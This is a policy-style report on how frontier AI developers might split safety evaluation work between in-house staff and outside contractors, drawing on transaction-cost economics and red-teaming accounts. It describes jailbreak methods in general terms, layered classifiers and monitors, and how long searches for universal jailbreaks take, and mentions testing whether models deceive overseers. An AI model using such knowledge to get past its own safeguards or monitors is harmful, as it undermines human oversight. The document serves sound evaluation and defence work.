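# Dividing AI safety evaluations between in-house teams and outside contractors

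## What a safety evaluation involves and who does the work now

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitors meant to stop people from using a model to cause harm. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run these tests during training and again before release. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes repeated rounds of testing and fixing before the developer decides whether to release the model.

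The developer's own employees, the in-house team, do much of the safety testing. Hired firms, nonprofits, government institutes and members of the public do the rest.

### One evaluation from start to finish

OpenAI's account of how it tested ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological risk illustrates the stages of an evaluation. Testers begin with a threat model, a statement of who might do harm with the model, by what route, and what currently prevents them. In this case, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the concern was that the model might bring a motivated novice materially closer to competent work on a biological threat. Experts can make such a threat model more precise by identifying the abilities a weapon-maker cannot do without, and the tests then focus on those abilities. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from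 the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, calls identifying these abilities a bottleneck assessment.

In task design, evaluators turn the threat model into tasks for the AI to attempt. In biology, these are often questions about wet-lab protocols, the step-by-step procedures for handling real biological material. OpenAI took a looser approach and asked a panel of specialists to try out their own scenarios, each covering a project from beginning to end.

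To test a safeguard, the designer writes attacks instead of tasks. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail, to find the weaknesses before others do. Many attacks are already well known. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* lists misleading instructions, role-playing, repeated questioning, and a slower method in which a user gradually shifts the context until a model that at first answered properly gives out harmful information. Attack research is the search for kinds of attack that nobody has yet turned into a test.

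The next step is elicitation, which means getting the strongest performance a model can give. Testers learn very little from a refusal about whether the model could have answered, so OpenAI gave its specialists a "helpful-only" version, which engineers had trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. Elicitation also involves the harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code through which a model acts during a test. A tester with a poor harness may conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability when the ability is only hard to elicit.

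Good elicitation takes time, and outside testers often have little. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before the model's release, but SecureBio received four, according to its own disclosure, which NPR reported. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

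Execution means running the tasks, usually many times because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Testers do this in a test environment, a set of computers and networks that should have no open route to the outside world. They must record which checkpoint they used (a saved version of the model from one point in its training), along with the harness and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. These details matter when outsiders repeat a developer's test. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outsiders often find errors in the original implementation, or find that the model's results change substantially with small changes to the prompt.

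Someone then has to grade the answers. An answer key is enough for a multiple-choice test, but open-ended work needs a rubric and a judge, who may be a person or another model. OpenAI's specialists scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice, and marked where it gave step-by-step help and where it gave only summaries. In this report, "routine execution" means running, varying and grading tests whose method is already fixed.

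Evaluators then have to interpret the scores. A high score on questions about pathogens could mean that a model can help build a weapon, or only that it has a decent grasp of ordinary microbiology. The Frontier Model Forum similarly cautions that "capture the flag" exercises in cybersecurity, in which the model hunts for a hidden string of text on a computer system, may measure puzzle-solving more than the ability to carry out attacks. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is also very hard to ensure that results hold outside the specific settings of the test.

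The last step is the decision on release. The Frontier Model Forum describes two steps typical of developers' safety frameworks. In-house assessors first judge whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with making weapons of mass destruction. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI starts with automated tests. If its Safety Advisory Group asks for more, it moves to "deep dives", which can include expert red teaming, laboratory studies and outside evaluators. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework at 25% on replication by third parties, because the company commits to outside testing only where it decides that a deployment warrants it.

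After the decision, the developer usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and tests. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), publishing this report builds public trust by offering evidence for safety claims and lets outsiders examine the methods.

### Who the outsiders are

People in the field use "external" for at least five sorts of tester, and these differ in which of the stages they control.

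Labour suppliers provide people, from crowd workers who write and rate prompts to specialists with doctorates. The developer writes the instructions and interprets the answers. OpenAI's biology panel nearly fit this arrangement. Although its members devised their own scenarios, they reported through structured surveys, and OpenAI decided what the answers implied.

Specialist testing firms sell testing methods as well as staff time. Irregular, a security company, published an assessment of GPT-5 after OpenAI reviewed the text. Large consultancies have begun to enter this market, and in September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture.

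Nonprofit evaluators mostly choose their own research questions. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. Donations fund METR, though it says developers have also supplied model access and tokens, the units they use to measure model usage. SecureBio and Transluce are also nonprofit evaluators.

Government institutes answer to ministries rather than customers. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test models from the leading developers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists nine countries and the European Union as members of the network, which dates from November 2024. An institute's evaluation is still limited in time, and the UK AI Security Institute describes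 an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a given system's capabilities and vulnerabilities.

The last group is members of the public, who report flaws they run into without being assigned to look for them. In a talk, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, argued that they matter because they cover more than internal teams can. He estimated that about a billion people use these systems, in many languages that no internal team speaks fluently. People who report security holes in conventional software have legal protection, platforms to receive their reports, and rewards (Google alone paid out $12 million in a year). Longpre found little of this for most AI flaws other than security holes, so people emailed one company, posted on social media or kept quiet.

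The whole organised field is small. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, put it to NPR at a few dozen organisations worldwide.

### Why a hired tester is not thereby independent

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) reports the older terms that auditors use for these relationships. In a first-party audit, a company audits its own products. In a second-party audit, the other party to a contract, such as a public agency buying an AI system, does the audit or hires someone to do it. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body does the work, typically against standards set beforehand.

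Writers on AI have borrowed these terms loosely, and they classify a firm that a developer pays to test its model in different ways. OpenAI calls such firms third-party assessors. Longpre classes OpenAI's paid red-teaming network as second party, along with the UK AI Security Institute, and reserves "third party" for users, journalists and researchers at large. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) would call the paid firm an "external" auditor and reserve "third-party" for auditors the company has not hired. *AI auditing* (2024) counts any auditor that has a contract with its target as internal. Readers can therefore learn very little from a claim that a third party has tested a model unless they know who wrote the contract and what it says.

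Here, a contractor is an outside firm or person the developer pays to do specified evaluation work. An independent evaluator is an outside body that reaches its own conclusions and can publish them, whether or not the developer pays it. A contractor can also be an independent evaluator, but the contract alone doesn't make it one, because it may let the developer set the scope and approve publication.

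*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) offers a better test of independence than whose name is on the report. It looks at "design authority", meaning who defined the harms, the measures and the scoring, who chose what to test, and who led the analysis. A firm can do all the execution and grading without having had a say in any of the judgements that determined the result.

Sometimes the developer runs the experiment and outsiders review its work. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain it to a high level of biological or cyber capability. Few organisations outside the large laboratories have the infrastructure for that experiment, so OpenAI ran it and asked outsiders to review the method. The reviewers did not have to repeat the experiments, but OpenAI says their comments changed the final procedure.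 OpenAI made the final decisions, and recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others.

### How the work divides at present

Most safety evaluation work is done in-house. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers also control most outside evaluation, largely deciding what gets assessed, who tests, who pays, what the public sees and how to interpret the results. The law has so far required little. California passed a scheme in September 2026 to designate independent verifiers, but it doesn't require developers to use one. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028.

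*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, mapped every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation that did it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 from outside, or a little over two per card. The same few outside organisations worked for many of the developers, and in some cases an evaluator had received money from a developer whose models it helped to evaluate. Funding came from a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

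Some developer money reaches evaluators as research grants rather than as fees for testing a particular model. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists research grants to Apollo Research, SecureBio and FAR.AI, all of which also evaluate models. A grant to build a tool ties an evaluator to developers less closely than a testing contract does, but a count of funders has to include it.

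The 68% is a share of only the evaluations that developers chose to cite, and according to the study, the visible network reflects only what evaluators and funders disclose. The data therefore omit tests that never reached a system card and grants that were never disclosed. Contract workers who graded answers under the developer's name would probably appear as internal, if they appear at all. The figure also doesn't measure effort, because an automated benchmark that takes an afternoon and a laboratory study that takes months can each count as one evaluation. A single test can involve both in-house and outside teams, since a developer can easily run a test that a nonprofit wrote. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* notes that the boundary between developing an evaluation and conducting it is sometimes blurred. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluation reports disclose the auditor's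 identity, access to resources and review arrangements, among other things, which would resolve much of this uncertainty.

Counting outsiders' own publications gives a fuller picture of their work. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* found 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, with 1,120 distinct findings. For social effects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared 186 developers' release reports with 248 third-party sources and judged the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial. Outsiders evidently do a lot of evaluation that never enters a system card. But most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible systems, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier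 AI Auditing*. Embedded evaluators, independent testers who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, are a recent attempt to change that.

### A proposal for dividing the work

One common proposal is to keep attack research in-house and contract out the routine running of tests. People who search for new attacks benefit from knowing the model closely, and what they find is dangerous if it reaches people who would misuse it. Running a fixed test ten thousand times mostly takes time and care, which a developer can hire contractors to provide.

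Developers already do something like the second half of the proposal. The Frontier Model Forum lists "supplementation" among the uses of outside assessors, which includes extra capacity during periods of intensive testing. But the same list also includes outsiders applying methods they choose themselves and attacking safeguards, work that the proposal would leave to employees. There is therefore something to lose whether or not developers adopt the proposal, and four effects matter in judging it.

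How the work is divided affects independence, retained expertise, confidentiality and reliability. Independence depends on whether anyone outside the company gains the standing to reach an unwelcome conclusion and make it known, or whether only the labour moves. Staff who no longer run their own tests may lose their feel for how the model fails, and an outside field that only ever receives finished scripts will train few people who can invent an attack. Unreleased models, unpatched attacks and the hazardous answers that a successful test produces all become harder to keep confidential as more people handle them. Results are reliable if they are correct and another competent team would get them too. Reliability can suffer in a handover, for instance when a contractor grades strictly by the rubric and passes over a strange transcript that the test's designer would have stopped to read.

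## Deciding which tasks can be handed over

The proposal to keep attack research in-house and contract out routine execution divides tasks by how new they are, which is only a rough guide. A developer can safely contract out some inventive work, because a successful attack is easy to confirm, and it may need to keep some repetitive work in-house, because the test questions are hazardous. The developer can sort tasks better by asking whether it can specify the task in advance, whether it can easily check the result, how secret the inputs are, how often the task recurs, and whether the value of the result depends on who produced it.

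### Applying the five questions

A developer can specify a task if a competent stranger could do it from written instructions and deliver what the developer wanted. Running 2,000 fixed prompts at a fixed temperature meets that standard. Finding out whether a model will deceive its overseers does not, because nobody knows which transcripts matter until someone has read many of them. Red teaming is also hard to specify because testers haven't settled how to do it. At a December 2024 workshop on AI testing held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, participants from universities, government and companies acknowledged that the field had no best practices for red teaming (CSET, 2025).

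Checking a successful attack takes much less work than finding one, but a developer can't easily check a contractor's claim that it found none. If a contractor reports a prompt that makes the model give out dangerous instructions, an employee can confirm the result by running the prompt. If the contractor reports two weeks of searching without success, the developer can't tell whether the safeguard is strong or the contractor made little effort. As CSET notes, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that none does. A developer can therefore pay contractors for each attack they find, but it can't buy a verifiable assurance that no attacks remain.

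A task may require an unreleased model, a helpful-only version of it, an unpatched attack or a set of questions that the developer keeps private. Grading old answers to harmless questions requires none of these. Methods can be secret too. The Frontier Model Forum warns that outsiders may be unable to repeat a test exactly if doing so would reveal company-sensitive techniques or require infrastructure that the developer can't share securely.

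Tasks that recur are better suited to contractors because the developer has to pay for writing instructions, vetting people and setting up access before it gets any work back. It recovers those costs only if the same task is repeated. Running a test suite on every checkpoint counts as repeating a task, but even a long series of investigations doesn't if each one needs a new method.

Finally, some results are worth more when an outsider produces them. A correct grade on a multiple-choice answer is equally useful whoever gave it, but readers outside the company know that the developer gains from a finding that its model is safe to release. An outsider who controls the design and the conclusions can give that finding credibility that no employee can. This can outweigh the other four considerations, so a developer may have good reason to bring in an outsider for secret, unrepeatable work that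 is hard to specify. It should then pay for the evaluator's judgement and time, since it can't sensibly pay per unit of output.

The table applies the questions to the stages of an evaluation. The ratings are judgements about a typical case.

| Task | Can the developer specify it? | Is checking cheap? | Secrecy of inputs | Does it recur unchanged? | Does it matter who does it? | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
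| Threat model | No | No | Medium | Rarely | Somewhat | In-house, with outside experts |
| Task design | Partly | Partly, through expert review | High for unpublished tasks | Sometimes | Yes, for public claims | Shared |
| Attack research | No | For successes only | High | No | Sometimes | In-house team plus outside searchers |
| Running known attacks | Yes | Yes | Medium | Often | Little | Contract out or automate |
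| Elicitation | Partly | No | High | Rarely | Somewhat | Mostly in-house |
| Running fixed tests | Yes | Yes, by rerunning a sample | Depends on the model version | Often | Little | Contract out or automate |
| Grading with an answer key | Yes | Yes | Low to medium | Often | Little | Automate |
| Grading open-ended answers | Partly | Partly, by regrading a sample | High for hazardous answers | Often, once the rubric settles | Sometimes | Contract out after a trial |
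| Interpreting scores | No | No | Medium | No | Yes | In-house and, separately, an independent evaluator |
| Release decision | No | No | High | No | Yes, because the developer must answer for it | In-house |

Elicitation is a poor candidate for a fixed-price contract, even though it looks more like routine engineering than attack research does. If the contractor reports a low score, the developer would have to repeat the work to find out whether the contractor had given up early.

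Grading open-ended answers is the hardest task to decide on. *Should I outsource annotation & labeling to a third party?*, an undated hamel.dev guide for teams that build AI products, advises against outsourcing error analysis, the systematic reading of outputs to learn how a system fails. It argues that a rubric never fully captures an expert's tacit knowledge, and that outsourcing the reading cuts the link between seeing a failure and knowing how to fix it. The guide makes exceptions for mechanical tasks such as spotting a phone number, well-defined work such as translation, and hired subject experts, such as the fourth-year medical students AnkiHub hired to evaluate medical content. This is practitioners' advice without data, but the reasoning also applies to safety transcripts. The guide's main remedy, appointing one internal expert as the final judge of quality, applies less well. It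 suits a company deciding what its own product should do but won't persuade anyone who doubts the company's safety claims.

### Why firms make some things and buy others

The economics behind the first four questions began with the question of why firms exist if markets can coordinate production through prices and people could in principle buy every task separately. Coase (1937) argued in *The Nature of the Firm* that using the market has a cost, because buyers have to discover the relevant prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many of those contracts with one, under which an employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits.

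Coase thought this mattered most for services. The longer a service contract runs, the harder it is for the buyer to forecast what it will want. The parties therefore agree on general terms and let the buyer decide the details later. The buyer cares which of several courses the supplier takes, even if the supplier does not.

Attack research fits this description closely. A new lead can change what the developer wants done the next day. An employee can switch after a short conversation, whereas a contractor with a fixed list of deliverables may need a new agreement. This is a reason for the developer to secure the right to direct the work, which it can do without hiring anyone. Coase accepted that no sharp line separates a firm from a contract that gives the buyer a lot of control over the work. In his sense, contract graders who take daily instructions from the developer's staff are largely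 part of the firm. Such an arrangement gives the developer flexibility but doesn't make the evaluation any more independent.

Coase also explained that a firm grows until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it, and that the cost of organising rises as the tasks become less alike. A developer that has to test whether its models help with virology and network intrusion, and whether they can be misused in dozens of languages, will probably reach that point for some of these tests.

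Coase's account leaves open which tasks are expensive to buy. Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, named three factors: how uncertain the work is, how often it recurs, and how much the parties must invest in assets or skills that are of little use elsewhere. He gave the most weight to specialised investment. A buyer may have many bidders at the start, but the winner learns the job and becomes costly to replace. The supplier also has reason to stay, because its new skills are worth less to other customers. Either side can then hold out for better terms whenever circumstances require a change to the contract.

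In evaluation, most of the specialised investment is in people. A contractor's staff learn the developer's harness and logging tools, and how the model tends to fail. Written instructions transfer only part of this knowledge. Williamson cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who saw a new imported machine for blowing light bulbs in Hungary fail for a year to make one flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked in Germany. Evaluators face a similar problem when they repeat someone else's test, because the original procedure is often difficult to document fully, as the Frontier Model Forum notes.

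Williamson expected buying to be cheaper than doing the work in-house when the work needs little special investment, partly because a supplier can pool demand from many customers. This is plausible for general graders, because a labour supplier can move them between clients. It is less plausible for a small specialist firm if several developers want the same biologists in the month before a release.

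In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) restated the prediction that firms buy generic work from outside and bring work in-house as specialised investment builds up and serious disruptions become likely. He reported that researchers had run more than 800 empirical tests of the theory by 2006, with broadly supportive results. Those tests predate the evaluation of frontier AI models, so they support the general pattern but not any particular row of the table.

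According to the lecture, buyers can also redesign a product so that it needs less specialised investment, at some sacrifice in performance. Similarly, a developer could write its tests for a widely used open harness instead of its internal tools. Several contractors could then compete for the work, though elicitation would probably be weaker.

Williamson's theory fits safety evaluation badly. He assumes that the parties want to economise on cost and, for the most part, takes the product as given. In safety evaluation, the product depends on who makes it, since a regulator may value an outside finding more than an identical one from the developer. Williamson also regards long, close relationships as an asset because they build trust and survive stress, but that closeness can give an evaluator a reason to soften bad news about a client it depends on.

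### Why contractors cut costs where the contract leaves quality open

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models a government that must choose between an employee and a contractor to run a service, such as a prison, but cannot write everything it cares about into the contract. The manager can put effort into cutting costs or improving quality. Neither kind of change breaches the contract, and no court could verify either.

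Effort spent on cutting costs, e, saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), while effort spent on improving quality, i, brings a net gain of β(i). The two sides together do best when one more unit of either kind of effort brings exactly one unit of net benefit. This means c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1, where the prime marks the effect of a little more effort.

A contractor keeps all of the savings and bears none of the damage, so it cuts costs too far, stopping only when c′(e) = 1. It has to negotiate payment for any improvement in quality. Under the model's assumption that the two sides split the gain equally, the contractor stops at ½β′(i) = 1 and improves quality too little.

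An employee needs the buyer's approval for both cost cuts and quality improvements, so the buyer can weigh the damage before a cost cut goes ahead. But the employee receives at most half of any gain, and less if the buyer could carry out the idea with somebody else. The employee's share is λ/2, where λ is the fraction of the gain that depends on that particular person. Employees therefore put too little effort into both kinds of change. In this model, contracting always leads to lower costs than employment, but quality can be higher or lower.

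Suppose a contract for grading transcripts fixes the price per transcript, the turnaround time and the graders' qualifications. If careful reading takes ten minutes and skimming takes four, a contractor who skims saves six minutes per transcript, is paid the same and doesn't breach the contract. An in-house grader on a salary gains much less from skimming, though a tired or overworked one may do it anyway.

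Hart and colleagues apply their model to several public services, and these make useful comparisons:

- Garbage collection is a good candidate for contracting because cutting costs does little harm to quality. Running a fixed, automated test is similar.
- Weapons procurement can suffer badly from cost cutting, but the buyer can write performance requirements into the contract, and suppliers have strong reasons to innovate. Paying for attacks that the developer can reproduce comes close to this.
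- Foreign policy is unsuitable because nobody can describe in advance what the job will require. Threat modelling and open-ended investigation have the same difficulty.
- Prison contracts can be long and detailed and still leave out much of what matters. Contracts for grading open-ended answers are at risk of this.

Even a long contract may leave much about quality unspecified, as the prison case shows. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons, but most of them were about having written procedures, and its standard on the use of force was vague. ESMOR, a company that ran an immigration detention centre in New Jersey, could hire guards whose previous job was guarding goods in warehouses without breaching its contract. It did break the contract's training requirements, and the government did not do all it could to enforce them. A riot followed in June 1995.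 Hart and colleagues acknowledge that there was no systematic evidence comparing quality in public and private prisons, so the case shows how such a contract can fail but not how often this happens. A longer specification won't help an AI developer much unless somebody checks the contractor's work and acts on what they find.

The weapons comparison also counts against keeping all attack research in-house. The model predicts that a contractor who can prove success and earn money from it will innovate more than an easily replaced employee. Coase's argument about changing direction favours the employee, but the two arguments can both be right because they concern different parts of the job. An outside researcher can look for attacks on a released product and submit the ones that work, while an employee follows up a strange result in an unreleased AI model.

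Some of the model's assumptions don't hold for safety evaluation, including the assumption that cost cuts never do more damage than they save. A grader who skims past evidence of a dangerous ability could easily cause more harm than six minutes' pay, so the model may understate the danger of contracting.

Hart and colleagues also assume that employees are easier to replace than contractors. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* criticises this assumption as imposed from outside the model, and instead derives public managers' weak incentives from their lack of control, which makes it rational to give them looser budgets. In an AI company, a researcher who knows how the model fails may be very hard to replace. If so, λ is close to 1, and the researcher has about as much reason to improve quality as a contractor has.

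A more serious mismatch is that the basic model assumes a public-spirited buyer. The employee's need for approval protects quality only if the approver wants quality. A developer close to a release date may prefer a quick and reassuring answer, and it can impose that preference on employees more easily than on an outsider with a right to publish. Competition among contractors won't necessarily correct this. Hart and colleagues expect competition to protect quality when customers can judge it, as they think parents can with schools, and to protect it less when customers can't, as with hospitals. Buyers of red teaming are more like hospital patients, because they have no agreed way to tell a thorough search from a superficial one.

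### A worked example

The following example uses invented figures. A developer needs to grade model outputs against a rubric, and each output takes 3 minutes. Its own staff cost $150 an hour and contractors cost $40. If contractors do the grading, staff regrade 10% of the outputs as a check. Before contractors can start, staff also spend 120 hours, at a cost of $18,000, writing down what they know in a specification that outsiders can follow.

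In-house grading costs $7.50 per output, which is 3 minutes at $150 an hour. Contract grading costs $2.75 per output, which is $2.00 for the contractor plus $0.75 for the staff check. Each output graded outside saves $4.75, and dividing $18,000 by $4.75 gives a break-even point of about 3,800 outputs.

| Outputs | In-house | Contracted |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $3,750 | $19,375 |
| 3,800 | $28,500 | $28,450 |
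| 24,000 | $180,000 | $84,000 |
| 24,000, with a new specification every 2,000 | $180,000 | $282,000 |

The last row shows what happens when the method keeps changing. If the 24,000 outputs arrive at 500 a week for 48 weeks, the specification has to last almost eight weeks to pay for itself. If the developer changes its method every four weeks and rewrites the specification from scratch each time, it pays the $18,000 twelve times, and contracting costs $102,000 more than grading in-house.

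Most revisions would be smaller than that. With one full specification and eleven revisions, contracting still saves money if each revision takes less than about 58 staff hours. Before signing a contract, a developer can estimate how much time revisions will take from how often its rubric changed over the past few months and how long each change took to explain.

Handing over a task also saves nothing if staff have to check too much of the work. At 24,000 outputs and with a stable method, the saving disappears once staff have to regrade about 63% of the contractor's work. Tasks that nobody can check without redoing them will usually be too expensive to hand over.

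The calculation is somewhat unfair to contracting, because employees need a written rubric too, and a good specification remains useful if the developer later automates the grading. It also leaves out several things that could matter more than wages:

- **Errors.** If contractors misgrade 2% more of the outputs than staff would, that is 480 extra errors in 24,000. A random 10% check would catch about 48 of them. The remaining 432 would cancel the $96,000 saving if they cost the developer an average of about $220 each. One wrong grade on a result near a danger threshold could cost far more than that. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outside assessors who repeat tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, safety-critical or close to a threshold, and staff could choose some of their regrades in the same way.
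- **Leaks.** If a leak of the outputs would cost $10 million, an extra 1% chance of one is worth $100,000, slightly more than the whole saving. Nobody has good figures for either number, but a developer can at least ask whether it believes the added risk is well under 1%.
- **Lost learning.** Grading 24,000 outputs takes 1,200 hours. Staff would spend much of that time learning nothing new, but an odd transcript can suggest the next test.
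- **Credibility.** At 500 outputs, contracting costs $15,625 more than in-house grading. A developer might still pay it for a result that outsiders will believe, but it would have to hire an independent evaluator to get one.

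## Finding new attacks: what an in-house team gains and what it misses

In much of attack research, people find new attacks more easily when they work close to the model and to the colleagues who can repair it. The proposal to keep this research in-house is based on that advantage. But outsiders have found serious flaws, once after only six hours, in systems that a developer had already tested, so a developer that relies on its own staff alone will probably miss some.

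### From a suspicion to a repaired flaw

A new attack usually begins when a tester notices an odd answer, or hears that the next version of a model will accept a new kind of input, and suspects that the safeguards may not cover it. The tester probes the model several times to check. If a probe works, the tester tries to find out which other questions, products and models have the same weakness. Engineers then write a fix, and the tester attacks the repaired system again. A fix can create a new weakness, so testers often get their next idea for an attack while retesting.

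Generalisation matters most for jailbreaks, the prompting strategies that get a model past its safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a universal jailbreak as one that draws out detailed, harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a particular field. They worry about these most because building a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who can't check the answers needs reliable help with nearly all of them. A prompt that works once, on one question, would help that novice much less.

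Employees start with a better idea of where to look for new attacks. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that internal teams generally set the first testing priorities because they have seen the early results and know how the company developed the model. Employees can also test any checkpoint, with its safeguards on or off. Outsiders often get one version for a short time, and if it is an early version, their findings may be obsolete once the developer updates the model.

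Knowing how the safeguards work helps a tester generalise from individual attacks. GPT-5.5, for example, has several layers of protection against misuse in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's system card, the model refuses some requests, a fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second monitor examines those and blocks the most dangerous answers. An outsider who gets no answer may not know which layer was responsible, whereas an employee with the logs can find out, and can also see whether a successful attack beat one layer or all of them.

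Working outside the company probably slows contractors most when the developer has to fix a flaw they found. An employee can show an engineer the transcript, hear why the obvious fix won't work, and attack the next version that afternoon. A contractor has to write a report, wait for the developer to act on it, and then get access again. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, which would have left little time for even one such round.

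Until the developer fixes the vulnerability, anyone who learns of the attack can use it. Ahmad and colleagues list this as a hazard of red teaming, since exposing a little-known jailbreak can speed up misuse. A developer can keep an attack secret more easily if only a few of its employees know about it than if a contractor's staff know too.

Most of these advantages come from access, though, and a developer can give access to people it doesn't employ. The need for secrecy limits how many people can have access, but it doesn't require them to be employees.

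### Microsoft's experience with 100 products

The fullest account of in-house practice comes from Microsoft, which set up its AI Red Team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. The products included both standalone models and applications built around a model.

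The team starts with the damage a product could do and works backwards to how an attacker could cause it. This requires knowing what the product can do and where people will use it, because the same model is much more dangerous when it summarises patients' records than when it helps with creative writing. Employees can ask the product team for this information, while a contractor depends on whatever the developer thought to include in the brief.

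Microsoft already assigns the search for new attacks and the running of fixed tests to different teams. The red team leaves standard safety benchmarks to partner teams, because a benchmark can measure only harms that somebody has already defined. When newer models seemed more persuasive, the red team considered how a criminal might use them and built a working demonstration of an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation, which no existing benchmark covered. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that such findings can become new benchmarks, so the red team's work can also give the partner teams new tests to run.

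The red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to deal with them. In one operation, the red team found that a video-processing application used an outdated component with a well-known type of security flaw. The fix was to update the component and isolate it from the network. The flaw had nothing to do with the AI model, so a contractor hired only to test the model would have had no reason to look for it.

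Microsoft ran several rounds of attack and repair on its Phi-3 family of language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend such cycles because no single round makes a system secure, and because repairs can introduce new risks. In their view, the aim is to make a successful attack cost the attacker more than it is worth. A developer that wants many rounds has a good reason to keep the people who do them in-house.

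Another of their lessons is that simple attacks written by hand often worked as well as mathematically optimised ones, and sometimes better. Optimised attacks typically require full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give their users. If simple attacks work, outsiders, including criminals, can find them with an ordinary account, which is a reason not to keep the search wholly in-house.

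Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their own team's work, and they don't estimate how many flaws it missed or compare it with an outside team on the same product. Their account is good evidence of how an in-house team can work, but weaker evidence that such a team finds more than outsiders would. The team also brought in subject experts several times to assess content that neither its members nor a model could judge.

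### What a developer loses when its staff stop searching

A tester who has broken many models learns which odd answers are worth an afternoon's investigation, which fixes tend to fail a week later, and when a line of attack is exhausted. Little of this reaches written reports of successful attacks, because they leave out most of the failed attempts.

A developer that contracts out all of its attack research may not notice at first that it is losing expertise, because its staff still remember how the last model failed and can question the contractor's work closely. After a few releases, the models they know are no longer in use, some of the staff have left, and their replacements have never broken a model. In practice, the contractor then decides what counts as a thorough search for attacks.

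Knowledge of this kind can go out of date quickly. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months. Someone who last tried before that change would expect a contractor to spend far too little time on the work. CSET found a similar problem with tools when it examined 23 red-teaming resources. Those built around a fixed set of prompts can't cover new attack methods unless a developer keeps updating them, and many have no active developer.

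The loss matters most when a contractor reports that it found nothing. If the contractor searched for 20 hours, whether this is reassuring depends on how long a successful search takes. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks against one version of its constitutional classifiers, which are filters that monitor a conversation and block dangerous content. By the red-teamers' own estimates, this took an average of 27 hours.

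As a rough model, assume that every competent searcher has the same chance of success in each hour and needs T hours on average. The probability of finding nothing in t hours is then e^(−t/T). With T = 27 and t = 20, this is about 48%, so a competent contractor would miss a serious flaw almost half the time. It would have to search for about 81 hours to cut that chance to 5%. The real chance of a miss is higher, because the 27-hour average leaves out everyone who gave up.

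A developer whose staff have done such searches would know to pay for more than 20 hours and to ask for a log of the failed attempts. One without that experience might accept the 20-hour report as good news. It would also struggle to choose between two contractors, because the one that finds fewer flaws may have tested a safer model or may be worse at the job.

The studies of outsourcing in other industries that Williamson cited support keeping specialised work in-house, but they don't show whether a buyer's judgement declines after it stops doing the work. Microsoft's account provides no evidence on this either, because its red team never stopped doing the work. The loss of expertise is therefore a plausible inference, but these sources give no basis for estimating its size.

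Still, a developer can avoid this risk fairly easily. Reading contractors' reports won't preserve the skill of finding attacks, because the reader sees only the end of each search. Staff need to investigate some suspicions themselves from start to finish, including the retest. A developer could require this for at least one serious threat in every release and rotate the people who do it, so that the knowledge doesn't depend on a single researcher.

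### What testers learn from several developers' models

In-house staff get to know their company's models very well but have little to compare them with. If an expert takes seven hours to break the models' safeguards, the staff may not know whether that is unusually good or ordinary, but a team that tests several developers' models can tell them.

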